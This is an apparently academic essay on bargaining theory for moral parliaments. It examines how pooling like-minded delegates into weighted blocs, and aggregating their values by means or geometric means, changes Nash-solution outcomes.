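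It matters that the varieties agree. If they preferred ten different options and made no deal, each option would get 9 votes and the egoists' option would get 10. Egoism would win again under ordinary voting, even though nobody had sorted the delegates into parties. Newberry and Ord's claim therefore needs testing first on members with identical values, and then on members whose values are only similar.

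## Weighting a bloc of identical members

If the members of a bloc have exactly the same values, their shared delegate asks for what each member would ask for alone. Any change in the outcome after pooling must then come from a change in influence. Members of real blocs rarely agree so completely, but this case isolates the effect of the weights.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

Suppose three people must agree on how to split a dollar, and nobody gets anything unless all three agree. Each person's utility is the money they receive. The Nash solution gives each of them a third. Now two of them appoint a joint delegate and agree to split what it gets equally. If the two remaining delegates have equal weight, each gets half. Each member of the pair ends up with a quarter, while the other person's share rises from a third to a half.

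John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can do worse by bargaining together than alone. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. They conclude that forming a coalition is unprofitable in what they call pure bargaining, where no one gains unless everyone agrees.

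If k people out of n merge and the others stay separate, there are n − k + 1 delegates, and each member of the bloc gets 1/(k(n − k + 1)) of the dollar instead of 1/n. The first denominator is larger by (k − 1)(n − k), so the members lose by merging unless k is 1 (nobody merges) or n (everybody does). If four people out of ten merge, for example, their bloc gets a seventh of the dollar and each member gets about 3.6 cents instead of 10.

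When two people are merged into one delegate, they lose the same proportion of their utility whether they share a cause or divide the money between themselves, but each loses more in absolute terms if they share a cause. Suppose two of the three people want to spend the dollar on a wetland and the third wants to spend it on a school. With one delegate each, the Nash solution maximises x²(1 − x), where x is the wetland's share, and the wetland gets 2/3. With one delegate for the pair, it gets 1/2. Both supporters value all the money that goes to the wetland, so each loses a sixth of a dollar's worth of utility, compared with a twelfth when they were dividing the money.

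How much the paradox matters depends partly on whether people can refuse to join a bloc. *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, by Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, considers it less relevant when coalitions are fixed, as when countries negotiate over greenhouse gas emissions. That is reasonable for predicting which coalitions will form. But in a moral parliament the designer puts people into blocs, so someone who would lose by joining cannot refuse, which makes the loss harder to defend.

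The paradox also depends on the bloc acting as a single player. In *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, Imai recalls an earlier result with Naoki Watanabe that coalitions made no difference to the outcome when people splitting a dollar could sign binding agreements to share their winnings but could still bargain individually. Imai also gives an example in which one person's utility equals their money and the other two each have a utility equal to the square root of theirs. Bargaining separately from a disagreement point of zero, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the last two send one representative with the same square-root utility, the pair's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Giving that representative a weight of 2 restores the total to 1/2, because the weight squares the representative's utility, which gives back the original amount.

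### The right to talk

Chae and Heidhues explain the paradox by counting what they call rights to talk. Before the merger, each of the three people had one. Afterwards the pair has only one between them, so the outsider's share of these rights rises from a third to a half. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines a right to talk as the right to make a proposal.

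*Noncooperative Foundations of Bargaining Power in Committees* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2005) analyses a procedure that helps show why proposing matters. A random draw picks one party to make a proposal, and each party has a fixed chance of being picked. If everyone accepts the proposal, the bargaining ends. If anyone refuses, the talks may collapse, in which case everyone gets the disagreement point; otherwise there is another draw.

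Suppose a bloc has a 2/3 chance of proposing how to split a dollar, an outsider has a 1/3 chance, and each refusal carries a 10 percent risk that the talks collapse. The outsider can expect a third of the dollar if the talks continue, so they will accept 90 percent of that, or 0.3, which leaves the bloc 0.7 when it proposes. When the outsider proposes, they offer the bloc 90 percent of its expected 2/3, or 0.6. The bloc's average is 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 2/3, which matches its expected share. If the risk of collapse were 1 percent, the bloc would get 0.67 when it proposed and 0.66 when the outsider did, so it would hardly matter who proposed.

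Laruelle and Valenciano prove more generally that as the risk of collapse approaches zero, the outcome approaches the weighted Nash solution, with each party's weight equal to its chance of proposing. So a bloc has the same weight as an outsider if it proposes as often as the outsider does, however many people it represents.

The chance to propose can even outweigh votes. *Proposal Rights and Political Power* (Kalandrakis 2004) studies bargaining over a divisible good under a wide class of voting rules. It shows that, whatever the parties' voting rights and however impatient they are, any division of the good can be made their expected result by some assignment of the right to propose. A designer who allots votes carefully but leaves the order of proposals to chance therefore leaves much of the delegates' influence unsettled.

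Vidal-Puga fixes this by making a bloc's chance of proposing proportional to its number of members. His procedure has two stages. First, each bloc picks one of its members at random to suggest a division for everyone, and the bloc's other members must accept it. Then a draw selects one bloc's suggestion, and all the other blocs must accept it. A refusal may send everyone back to the start, or remove the proposer or the whole proposing bloc from the bargaining. His earlier version gave every bloc the same chance in the second draw. Weighting that draw by size gives each person the same chance of writing the final proposal whether or not they join a bloc. For the three people with a dollar, his formula again gives each of them a third, with or without the merger.

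He tests the repair on an example from Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which two people can merge against a third. This isn't pure bargaining, because smaller groups can earn something too. The first two people can earn 1 each on their own, the third can earn 2.6875, and all three together can earn 5.1875. Either of the first two can earn 3.875 with the third. The pair can earn 2.5 together if they know all the relevant facts, but only 2 if each has private information that the other can't rely on. The results for each member of the pair are as follows:

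| What the pair can earn together | Each member, bargaining separately | Each member, merged, with an equal chance for each bloc to propose | Each member, merged, with chances proportional to size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.219 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.135 | 1.125 | 1.167 |

Merging helps in the first row under either rule. If the three bargain separately, the third person can gain from the prospect of a deal with just one of the others. The merger rules out such deals. The 2.5 that the pair can earn by itself and the third person's 2.6875 add up to the full 5.1875, so there is no surplus to divide and the rule for proposing has no effect. In the second row, the two blocs have a surplus of 0.5 to divide. With equal chances to propose, the pair gets half of it, which isn't enough to make the merger worthwhile. With chances proportional to size, the pair gets two thirds, and each member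 gains from merging.

A moral parliament that acts only when everyone agrees resembles the dollar example more than the first row, because delegates can't make separate deals that leave the others out. Its blocs therefore can't count on the advantage that makes merging worthwhile in the first row. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) claims that the paradox disappears for convex games, in which a person adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it.

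The repair also lets a bloc gain from adding members who contribute nothing. Suppose two people must both agree before they can divide 1, so each gets 1/2. The second then joins forces with somebody who contributes nothing to any agreement. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, the first person's share falls to 4/12, the second's rises to 7/12, and the newcomer gets 1/12. Vidal-Puga defends this by comparing it to a negotiator who benefits from having to check with a spouse, because the other side then has two people to convince. The designer of a parliament therefore has to be careful about people who have no view. Suppose an eleventh person joins the ten who share a budget, cares about none of the four causes, and ends up in the bloc for sacred sites because the sorting method has to put them somewhere. With weights by size, the share for sacred sites rises from 1/10 to 2/11, or about 18 percent, though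 still only one person supports that cause.

### Weights as copies of a delegate

Another justification for weighting by size doesn't depend on who makes proposals. In *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, Kalai (1977) dropped Nash's assumption that the two parties have equal standing. He showed that the solutions satisfying Nash's other conditions are precisely those that result from making copies of the parties and applying the ordinary, unweighted solution.

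If one party has two copies and the other has one, the unweighted product is (u₁ − d₁) × (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂), or (u₁ − d₁)² × (u₂ − d₂), which is the product for two parties with weights of 2 and 1. For a dollar split with a disagreement point of zero, this becomes x²(1 − x), where x is the first party's share. The product is largest at x = 2/3, where its slope, 2x − 3x², is zero. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 work the same way, because multiplying both by 5 gives three copies and two copies without changing which outcome ranks first. The algebra holds for any number of parties.

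For people with identical values, the copies are the people themselves, so one delegate with a weight of 4 can replace four delegates, provided that the disagreement point stays the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the corresponding property in their model of moral uncertainty clone independence. It requires that someone who divides their credence in a theory between two identical copies of it act as before. The weighted Nash solution has this property, but My Favourite Theory does not. Newberry and Ord's claim that a parliament needn't settle how to count theories therefore holds for identical delegates under the Nash solution as well as under a vote.

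The same algebra shows that giving blocs equal weight gives each person in a larger bloc less weight. Bergantiños and colleagues write the solution of Chae and Heidhues as a Nash product in which every person has their own term, with an exponent of one divided by the size of their bloc. Each of the four supporters of poverty relief would have a weight of 1/4, while the lone supporter of sacred sites would have a weight of 1.

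Bergantiños and colleagues also identify the assumption responsible for this. They show that the solution follows from five conditions. The first four are that it must leave no possible gain unused, must not depend on unchosen options, must not depend on units of measurement, and must treat symmetrical members of the same bloc alike. The fifth is that blocs dividing a fixed sum must each receive the same total. The ordinary Nash solution, with one equally weighted term per person, meets the first four but fails the fifth. The choice between the two solutions therefore depends on whether blocs or persons should have equal claims, and a designer can't use the other four conditions to decide that.

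### By size, equally or by square root

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions from a consistency condition and a few others. In these solutions, a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to a power α, which can be any non-negative number. Setting α to 0 gives every group equal weight, and setting it to 1 weights groups by size. The conditions do not determine α, so the designer needs some other reason for choosing a value.

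A common proposal in between is the square root, with an α of 1/2. In the ten-person example, the four blocs would have weights of 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, which add up to 6.15. The budget would be divided as follows under the three rules:

| Cause | Members | Weights by size | Equal weights | Weights by square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty relief | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Wilderness | 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
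| Disease research | 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Sacred sites | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Equal weights help disease research because its two supporters have lost only one delegate, while the larger blocs have lost more. When everyone is in a bloc, equal weights help the members of blocs that are smaller than average, which here means fewer than 2.5 members.

Weighting by size follows from the premise that each person should count equally. It also gives people no reason to misstate where one bloc ends and another begins. Under square-root weighting, if the supporters of poverty relief registered as two blocs of two, their combined weight would rise from 2 to 2.83, and their cause's share of the budget would rise from 33 to 41 percent. Any α below 1 rewards such splitting, and any α above 1 rewards merging. With an α of 2, poverty relief would get 53 percent of the budget as one bloc, and sacred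 sites would get about 3 percent.

Equal weights suit a parliament that represents views instead of people, if the designer finds all the views equally credible. They can also arise from bargaining between organised groups, whether or not they are fair. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, model two groups dividing a fixed surplus, each of which must ratify the deal by a supermajority of its own members. A group's total share doesn't depend on its size, but it rises if the group requires a larger supermajority. This may describe treaty negotiations well, but it gives no reason to ignore group size in a parliament whose purpose is to treat people equally.

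The case for the square root comes from voting. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, when governments were discussing the design of the United Nations. He assumed that there are two options and that every citizen is equally likely to favour either, independently of everyone else. A citizen influences their delegate only when the other votes in their country are tied. The chance of this is about 8 percent in a country of 101 voters and about 0.8 percent in a country of 10,001. The second country is roughly a hundred times as large, but each citizen's chance of breaking a tie is only ten times smaller. To give citizens of both countries the same overall influence, the second country's delegate therefore needs ten times, the square root of a hundred, the first delegate's chance of deciding the international vote.

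In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) extend the argument to questions with a range of answers, such as the level of a tax. Each delegate takes the position of their group's median member, and the assembly adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. If all individual preferences are independent, the median of a large group will usually lie near the centre. Its delegate is then more likely to hold the deciding position and needs less extra weight to give every citizen an equal say, so fair weights are again proportional to the square root of group size. But if preferences are similar within groups and differ between them, large groups lose most of this advantage. Kurz and colleagues find that a fairly small amount of such polarisation is enough to make weights proportional to group size the fair rule.

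A designer who sorts people by their values creates this kind of polarisation. Everyone in a bloc of identical members has the same preference, so the random differences that lead to the square root disappear. Penrose's reasoning suits countries, whose citizens disagree about most things, but it fails for the four blocs in the table. Someone might still choose the square root as a compromise between equal weights and weights by size, but then an α of 1/2 is no better justified than 0.4 or 0.7.

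### When a majority can decide

So far, the delegates have needed everyone's consent. Letting a majority decide can reverse the effect of merging. Suppose the four causes have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes, and any combination with at least six votes can decide how to spend the budget. The winning combinations that need all their members are 4 with 3, 4 with 2, and 3 with 2 and 1.

The Banzhaf index measures a party's power by counting the winning combinations that would lose without it. There are five of these for the party with 4 votes, three each for the parties with 3 and 2, and one for the party with 1. Their shares of power are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. Disease research has as much power as wilderness, despite having fewer votes, because replacing one with the other never changes whether a combination wins. If the parties with 4 and 2 votes merge, their bloc has all the power, because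 it has the six votes needed to win and the other parties can't win without it. Under the Nash solution with equal weights for delegates, the same merger would reduce the two causes' joint share of the budget from 1/2 to 1/3.

Delegates under majority rule might still look for a deal that everyone accepts. Laruelle and Valenciano study committees that do this knowing that any winning coalition could impose an agreement. Starting from conditions like Nash's, they derive a weighted Nash solution whose weights are an index of voting power. With one more condition, this must be the Shapley-Shubik index, which is each party's chance of casting the deciding vote when the parties line up in random order. In the ten-person example it gives the same twelfths as the Banzhaf index, so a unanimous deal would divide the budget into about 0.42, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.08. If the groups of four and two merged,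 the other two causes would have zero weight and get nothing.

No pair of causes would lose joint power by merging in this example, and most would gain. By the Shapley–Shubik index, the parties with 3 and 2 votes would go from a combined 1/2 to 2/3. The parties with 2 and 1 votes would stay at a combined 1/3, but their merger would raise wilderness from 1/4 to 1/3 at the expense of poverty relief. Accordingly, *United We Vote* (Eguia, 2006) works out when a voting bloc benefits its members and when it benefits outsiders.

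Power indices treat the parties' votes as though they could fall in any combination. If the holders of the 4 votes and the 2 votes always wanted the same thing, they would already have voted together and won every time, whatever their power index, so appointing a joint delegate would change nothing. Merging helps by committing the two parties to vote together on questions where they would otherwise have differed. Four people with identical values therefore gain nothing this way from pooling their votes if the bloc keeps all four. If it keeps only one, they lose for the same reason as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

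Under proportional chances voting, combining a bloc's members into one delegate doesn't change the bloc's influence, provided the delegate keeps all their votes. Six votes out of ten give an option a 60 percent chance of winning, whether one delegate casts them or six do. The effects of pooling are therefore easier to predict than under majority rule, where a single extra vote can take a bloc from partial to complete control.

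It also means that "weight" as a number of votes can differ from "weight" as an exponent. If the ten-person committee needs nine votes to decide, the supporter of sacred sites has a vote but no power, because the other three causes already have nine votes. If it needs all ten, each cause has a veto, and the four have equal power despite their different sizes. Laruelle and Valenciano (2008), in *Bargaining in Committees of Representatives*, ask which voting rule suits delegates who bargain on behalf of groups of different sizes. For groups of identical members, the results above suggest choosing a rule that makes each delegate's power index proportional to the size of the group, so that the weights match those its members would have had separately.

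That is not always possible. With four parties, the Shapley–Shubik index can only be a whole number of twelfths, so no voting rule gives poverty relief exactly 4/10 of the power. Requiring six votes comes fairly close, but requiring seven gives poverty relief 7/12 and disease research 1/12. A designer who wants weights of exactly 4, 3, 2 and 1 should put them directly into the Nash formula or use proportional chances voting, rather than rely on seat counts.

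### Counting size twice

A bloc's size can also affect the disagreement point. In one option that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider for moral theories, a lottery picks which theory the person follows if there is no deal, and each theory's chance equals the person's credence in it. A theory with more credence then starts from a better position. Their formula already uses credences as exponents, so with this disagreement point credence counts in two places.

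For example, suppose one view has 90 percent support and another has 10 percent. Let x and y be their utilities, both at least zero, with any pair possible as long as x² + y² ≤ 1. Each view can get 1 if the other gets nothing, but both can get about 0.71 if they compromise. If a lottery picks the winning view after talks fail, the disagreement point is (0.9, 0.1), because the first view has a 90 percent chance of getting 1 and the second has a 10 percent chance.

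| Where size counts | Disagreement point | Weights | Result for the large view | Result for the small view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the disagreement point only | (0.9, 0.1) | equal | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| In the weights only | (0, 0) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| In both | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

If size counts only in the weights, maximising 0.9 ln x + 0.1 ln y on the curve x² + y² = 1 gives x² = 0.9 and y² = 0.1, so x is about 0.95 and y about 0.32. If size counts only in the disagreement point, maximising (x − 0.9)(y − 0.1) on the same curve gives similar results. Counting size in both places gives the large view slightly more utility and cuts the small view's utility roughly in half.

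This can happen without anybody deciding to count size twice. Suppose ten people have one equally weighted delegate each, and nine of them hold the first view. If the delegates fail to agree, the parliament draws one person at random and does what that person wants. The nine identical terms in the Nash product amount to a weight of 9, and the random draw produces a disagreement point of (0.9, 0.1), so the result is the last row of the table. Replacing the nine delegates with one whose weight is 1, while keeping the same random draw, would move the result to the first row and raise the dissenter's utility from 0.16 to 0.29 without any change in anybody's values.

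The last row can be justified in some cases. If the lottery really would take place, for instance because the parliament's rules require a proportional chances vote, a person in the majority has good prospects without a deal, and their delegate can fairly take those prospects into account. But the designer usually chooses both the rules and the weights. Someone who thinks that nine people should have nine times the influence of one can achieve this through the weights, with a disagreement point that doesn't depend on how many people hold each view, or through the lottery, with equal weights for the two views. Doing both gives the majority more influence than that principle supports.

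Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) applies an approach like the second one to moral uncertainty. Each theory's representative receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and the representatives then trade with each other. A designer who turned this into a Nash calculation, with those shares as the disagreement point, would have to avoid using the credences again as exponents.

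Double counting is hard to spot in a simple test. In the ten-person budget, a deal offers the delegates no gain over a lottery, so when the lottery is the disagreement point, the result is the same whatever weights the designer uses. The weights affect the result only when the parties can gain from a compromise. A designer should therefore test the weights on a case with a curved frontier of possible outcomes, like the one in the table, before trusting them.

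If the disagreement point doesn't depend on size, it has to be defined some other way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that one possibility is the worst available outcome for each party, but this can let options that nobody wants affect the result. In one of their examples, Abdullah must choose among grant applications while unsure whether animals matter morally. On the view that all sentient creatures count, cash transfers to poor communities score 10, vegan leaflets score 20, and wiping out a disease in one region scores 15. On the view that only humans count, the scores are 10, 0 and 9. With equal weights and the worst of these scores as the disagreement point, the Nash solution picks the disease project because it has the largest product of gains, 5 × 9 = 45.

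A fourth application then arrives, for cruel and useless experiments on rats, which scores −50 on the first view and 0 on the second. If it counts towards the worst outcome, the disagreement point for the first view drops from 10 to −50. The product for the disease project becomes 65 × 9 = 585, and that for cash transfers becomes 60 × 10 = 600, so the money now goes to cash transfers. An application that isn't worth funding on either view has changed the decision, and the new result is worse on the first view, which gives the experiments the lower score. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose taking the worst outcome only from options for which no alternative scores higher on one view without scoring lower on the other. This excludes the experiments, so the money goes to the disease project again.

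A sufficiently lopsided disagreement point can overwhelm any weighting by size. Suppose 99 percent of people prefer option A to option B by 1 unit, and 1 percent prefer B to A by 1 unit. If talks fail, the majority ends up 1,000 units below its score for B, while the minority ends up 0.001 units below its score for A. The weighted Nash solution then selects B outright. The majority gains 1,000 units from B and 1,001 from A, a difference of only 0.1 percent. The minority gains 0.001 units from A and 1.001 from B, about a thousand times as much, so its preference decides the outcome even with a weight of 0.01.

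## Combining the values of members who differ

The four supporters of poverty relief and the two supporters of disease research want different things, so a delegate for all six can't ask for what each would ask for alone. The designer has to give this delegate a utility function that combines the six people's utilities into one number for each way of spending the budget. Some of the obvious functions leave the two supporters of disease research with nothing.

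### Three rules for one bloc

The most familiar rule is the mean. If x₁ is the share of the budget for poverty relief and x₃ the share for disease research, the mean utility of the six members is (4x₁ + 2x₃)/6. Another rule is the geometric mean, which multiplies the six utilities and takes the sixth root, (x₁⁴x₃²)^(1/6). Taking a root doesn't change which product is largest, so a delegate that maximises the geometric mean seeks the Nash bargaining solution among its own members. The delegate could also count only the worst-off member, making the bloc's utility the smaller of x₁ and x₃.

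Suppose this welfare bloc has a weight of 6, wilderness 3 and sacred sites 1. Under each rule, doubling the bloc's money doubles its utility if it spends the money in the same proportions. Its term in the Nash sum is therefore 6 ln y plus a constant, where y is its total share of the budget. So the bloc gets 0.6 of the budget whichever rule it uses, and the rule determines only how it divides that 0.6.

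| Rule for the welfare bloc | Poverty relief | Disease research |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.6 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Worst-off member | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A unit of money adds 4/6 to the mean if it goes to poverty relief and 2/6 if it goes to disease research, so a delegate using the mean never funds the cause with fewer supporters. The geometric mean falls to zero if either cause gets nothing, and it is highest when the money is split four to two, in proportion to each cause's supporters. The worst-off rule ignores how many members support each cause, so it would divide the money equally even if five supported poverty relief and one supported disease research.

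The worst-off rule makes blocs attractive to people with unusual values. The lone supporter of sacred sites gets 0.1 with a separate delegate. In a bloc with the four supporters of poverty relief, the rule would give sacred sites half of the bloc's 0.5, or 0.25, and poverty relief would fall from 0.4 to 0.25. This result is hard to defend if the parliament is meant to count people equally.

Moore and colleagues present the three rules as one family, differing only in how strongly they penalise inequality. With no penalty, the rule is the sum, which ranks outcomes as the mean does; with a penalty of 1, it is the product; and with an unlimited penalty, it is the worst-off rule. A penalty of 0.5 would split the welfare bloc's money into 0.48 and 0.12. In their experiment, participants preferred the product to both the sum and the worst-off rule. The preference was weaker when participants saw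 numbers without charts, with 116 of 216 answers matching the product and 37 the sum. Participants were judging a compromise between separate groups, so the result applies to a bloc only if its members also see each other as separate parties.

### Why boundaries don't matter under geometric means

Let gᵢ be person i's gain over the disagreement point, uᵢ − dᵢ. Suppose a bloc has n members and its delegate's gain, G, is the geometric mean of theirs. The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so

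ln G = (1/n) × Σ ln gᵢ, summed over the bloc's members.

If the bloc's weight is its size, its term in the Nash sum is n ln G, and the n cancels:

n ln G = Σ ln gᵢ.

The bloc therefore contributes what its members would contribute through separate delegates. In the welfare bloc, 6 ln (x₁⁴x₃²)^(1/6) equals 4 ln x₁ + 2 ln x₃, the two terms that the six people had before. Each person's logarithm appears once in the sum over blocs, however the designer draws the boundaries, so the outcome is the same as with one delegate per person. If people have unequal weights, the same result holds when a bloc's weight is its members' total weight and each member's exponent is their fraction of that total.

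However, the delegate has to average the members' gains, not their raw utilities. Suppose two members have utilities of 0.4 and 0.9 under a proposal and would have 0.1 and 0.4 without a deal. The geometric mean of their gains, 0.3 and 0.5, is about 0.39. Taking the geometric mean of each pair of utilities before subtracting gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The difference is small here, but it means the logarithms no longer regroup.

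The Nash solution also has a property that *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) calls multilateral stability. If some parties' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate what remains, they reach the same result again. With wilderness fixed at 0.3 and sacred sites at 0.1, the other six people have 0.6 to divide, and the Nash solution among them gives 0.4 and 0.2, as it did when all ten bargained. The Nash solution is the only one with this property that also wastes nothing, treats the parties alike and does not depend on their units of utility.

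Chae and Heidhues's solution for bargaining between coalitions provides half of what is needed. It takes the geometric mean of the members' gains in each bloc, so it is a Nash solution both within and across blocs, but it gives every bloc equal weight regardless of size. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) supports this formula by proving that five other ways of solving games with coalitions all reduce to it when no group smaller than the full set of players can achieve anything alone.

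In the ten-person example, their solution gives the welfare bloc, wilderness and sacred sites 1/3 each, and the welfare bloc divides its third into 2/9 for poverty relief and 1/9 for disease research. Every cause gets something, but the boundaries between blocs still matter because the blocs have equal weights. If the welfare bloc split in two, each of the four blocs would get 1/4, and disease research would rise from 1/9 to 1/4. The boundaries stop mattering only when the designer uses both geometric means and weights by size.

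Ordinary means break the regrouping even with weights by size. The mean of a set of positive numbers is never lower than their geometric mean, and the two are equal only if all the numbers are equal. With four members at 0.4 and two at 0.2, for example, the mean is 0.333 and the geometric mean about 0.317. If A is a bloc's mean gain and n its size, a parliament that uses means therefore maximises

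Σ ln gᵢ (over all persons) + Σ n(ln A − ln G) (over all blocs).

Separate delegates would maximise the first sum. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if everyone in each bloc gains equally. The difference ln A − ln G is a measure of inequality that economists call the mean log deviation. Pooling by means therefore adds a bonus for inequality inside blocs but not for inequality between them. Members with identical values always gain equally if they start from the same disagreement point, so pooling them adds no bonus and is harmless.

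### Ten people in different blocs

The next table shows how the ten people's budget changes with the grouping when each bloc uses its members' mean utility. Blocs are weighted by size except in the third row. The last two columns give the sum of all ten people's utilities and the number of people whose cause gets no money.

| Delegates | Poverty | Disease | Wilderness | Sacred sites | Sum of utilities | People left with nothing |
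|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Welfare bloc of six, wilderness, sacred sites | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| The same blocs with equal weights | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Welfare bloc against the other four | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Poverty relief against everyone else | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.4 | 3 |
| One bloc of all ten | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 6 |

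Each bloc spends all its money on its largest cause, so a minority inside a bloc can get nothing for its own cause while increasing the budget of one it doesn't support. If the two supporters of disease research were left out of the parliament, poverty relief would have four of the eight remaining people and get half the budget. Including them in the welfare bloc raises that share to 0.6, and disease research still gets nothing.

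Wilderness gets anywhere from 0 to 0.6 depending on how the ten people are grouped, although three of them support it and none of the ten changes their mind. It does best when it is the largest cause in its bloc and the bloc also contains many supporters of smaller causes. A designer who wanted to protect wilderness could do so by putting the supporters of poverty relief in a separate bloc, and could defend the grouping by pointing out that each bloc's weight is proportional to its size.

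When each bloc's utility is the mean of its members' utilities, larger blocs also move the result away from the Nash product and towards the utilitarian sum. The sum of utilities rises from 3.0 with one delegate per person to 3.4 with three blocs, 3.6 with two and 4.0 with one. With a single bloc, the parliament maximises the logarithm of everyone's mean utility, which is equivalent to maximising the sum. As long as the supporters of each cause stay together, merging two blocs transfers all their money to the larger of their two leading causes, so neither the sum of utilities nor the number of people left with nothing can fall.

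In Sethi and Yoo's model of treaty negotiations, larger groups have more internal inequality. Delegating the bargaining increases that inequality and reduces the group's expected share, though including more members in the delegated committee makes the gains less unequal.

### When members partly agree

Minorities do badly in the example because a cause's last unit of money is worth as much to its supporters as the first, and nobody cares about anyone else's cause. If each person's utility is instead the square root of the share that goes to their cause, the division with one delegate per person stays the same, because taking the square root halves each logarithm. The welfare bloc's delegate, however, now maximises 4√x₁ + 2√x₃. The maximum is where the slopes of the two terms, 2/√x₁ and 1/√x₃, are equal, which makes x₁ four times x₃. The bloc still gets 0.6 in total, so poverty relief gets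 0.48 and disease research gets 0.12, compared with 0.2 if its two supporters had their own delegates.

How much this protects disease research depends on how fast extra money loses value. If utility is the share raised to the power p, the ratio between the two causes is 2 raised to the power 1/(1 − p). With p at 0.9, where extra money loses value slowly, the ratio is 1,024 to 1 and disease research gets less than a thousandth of the budget. With p at 0.2, it gets about 0.18 of the budget.

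Members may also value each other's causes. Suppose the supporters of each welfare cause value a unit spent on their own cause at 1 and a unit spent on the other at s. Pooling by means still sends all the bloc's money to poverty relief whenever s is below 1, so the supporters of disease research have a utility of 0.6s. If all ten people had separate delegates, the two supporters of disease research would have a utility of 0.2(1 + s) for s up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the separate delegates would also agree to spend nothing on disease research, because its supporters would already gain so much from poverty relief.

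| Value placed on the other welfare cause (s) | Utility of disease supporters, pooled by means | Their utility with separate delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

This makes "like-minded" more precise. In a bloc with a 2:1 majority, averaging the members' values has no effect on the outcome if each side values the other's cause at least half as much as its own. In a bloc divided nine to one, the threshold is only 1/9, because the one dissenter has so little weight that separate delegates would go along with the majority even if their values overlapped only slightly. Newberry and Ord's claim that a parliament needn't settle how to count similar theories therefore holds for some similar value systems, even when the parliament averages them, but it fails when the overlap is too small.

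A good compromise can also protect a minority. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two parties and three options. The first option is worth 1 to the first party and 0 to the second, the second is worth 0 to the first party and 1 to the second, and the third is a compromise worth 0.7 to both. The Nash solution picks the compromise when the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing the option with the highest weighted mean gives the same result, because the compromise has a mean of 0.7 and each extreme has a mean equal to its supporters' share of the total weight.

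Suppose the welfare bloc could fund clinics in poor districts, and a unit of money spent there was worth 0.7 to each of the six members. Two thirds of the members support poverty relief, which is just under 0.7, so the delegate would fund the clinics whether it used the mean or the geometric mean. If one more supporter of poverty relief joined, their share would rise to five sevenths, or 71 percent. A delegate using the mean would then move all the money from the clinics to poverty relief, and the utility of the two supporters of disease research would fall from 0.7 per unit to zero. A delegate using the geometric mean would keep 95 percent of the money in the clinics, and the utility of those two supporters would fall only to 0.67 per unit.

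The problem is easier to solve when members want private benefits rather than to support different causes. If two people pool their delegates to bargain over a dollar with a third, the pair's mean depends only on their total share, so their delegate would accept any division between them, even one of them taking everything. A binding agreement to share equally protects them both without lowering the mean. By contrast, an agreement to fund disease research would lower the welfare bloc's mean, so its delegate would have to follow something other than the mean to keep the agreement.

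### Comparing units inside a bloc

Unlike the Nash formula, a mean depends on the units in which utility is measured. If the two supporters of disease research reported all their utilities on a scale three times as long, the welfare bloc's mean would be (4x₁ + 6x₃)/6, and its delegate would give the whole 0.6 to disease research. Members could therefore gain influence within their bloc by reporting bigger numbers, even though doing so wouldn't give them influence over other delegates. The worst-off rule also depends on the units, but under that rule bigger numbers would reduce a member's share.

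A designer might try to solve the problem by rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same range. This changes nothing for the ten people, whose utilities already run from 0 if their cause gets nothing to 1 if it gets everything. In other cases the result can depend on which options are listed. Suppose a bloc has two members who hold the two views in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's grant-making example, one counting all sentient creatures and the other only humans. If the designer divides each person's scores by their range and adds the results, the disease project wins with 2.4, against 2 each for cash transfers and vegan leaflets. Including the useless experiments on rats as an option stretches the first person's range from 10 to 70, and cash transfers then beat the disease project by 1.14 to 1.11. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that measuring the spread only over serious options would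 avoid this, just as it does for the disagreement point in a Nash calculation.

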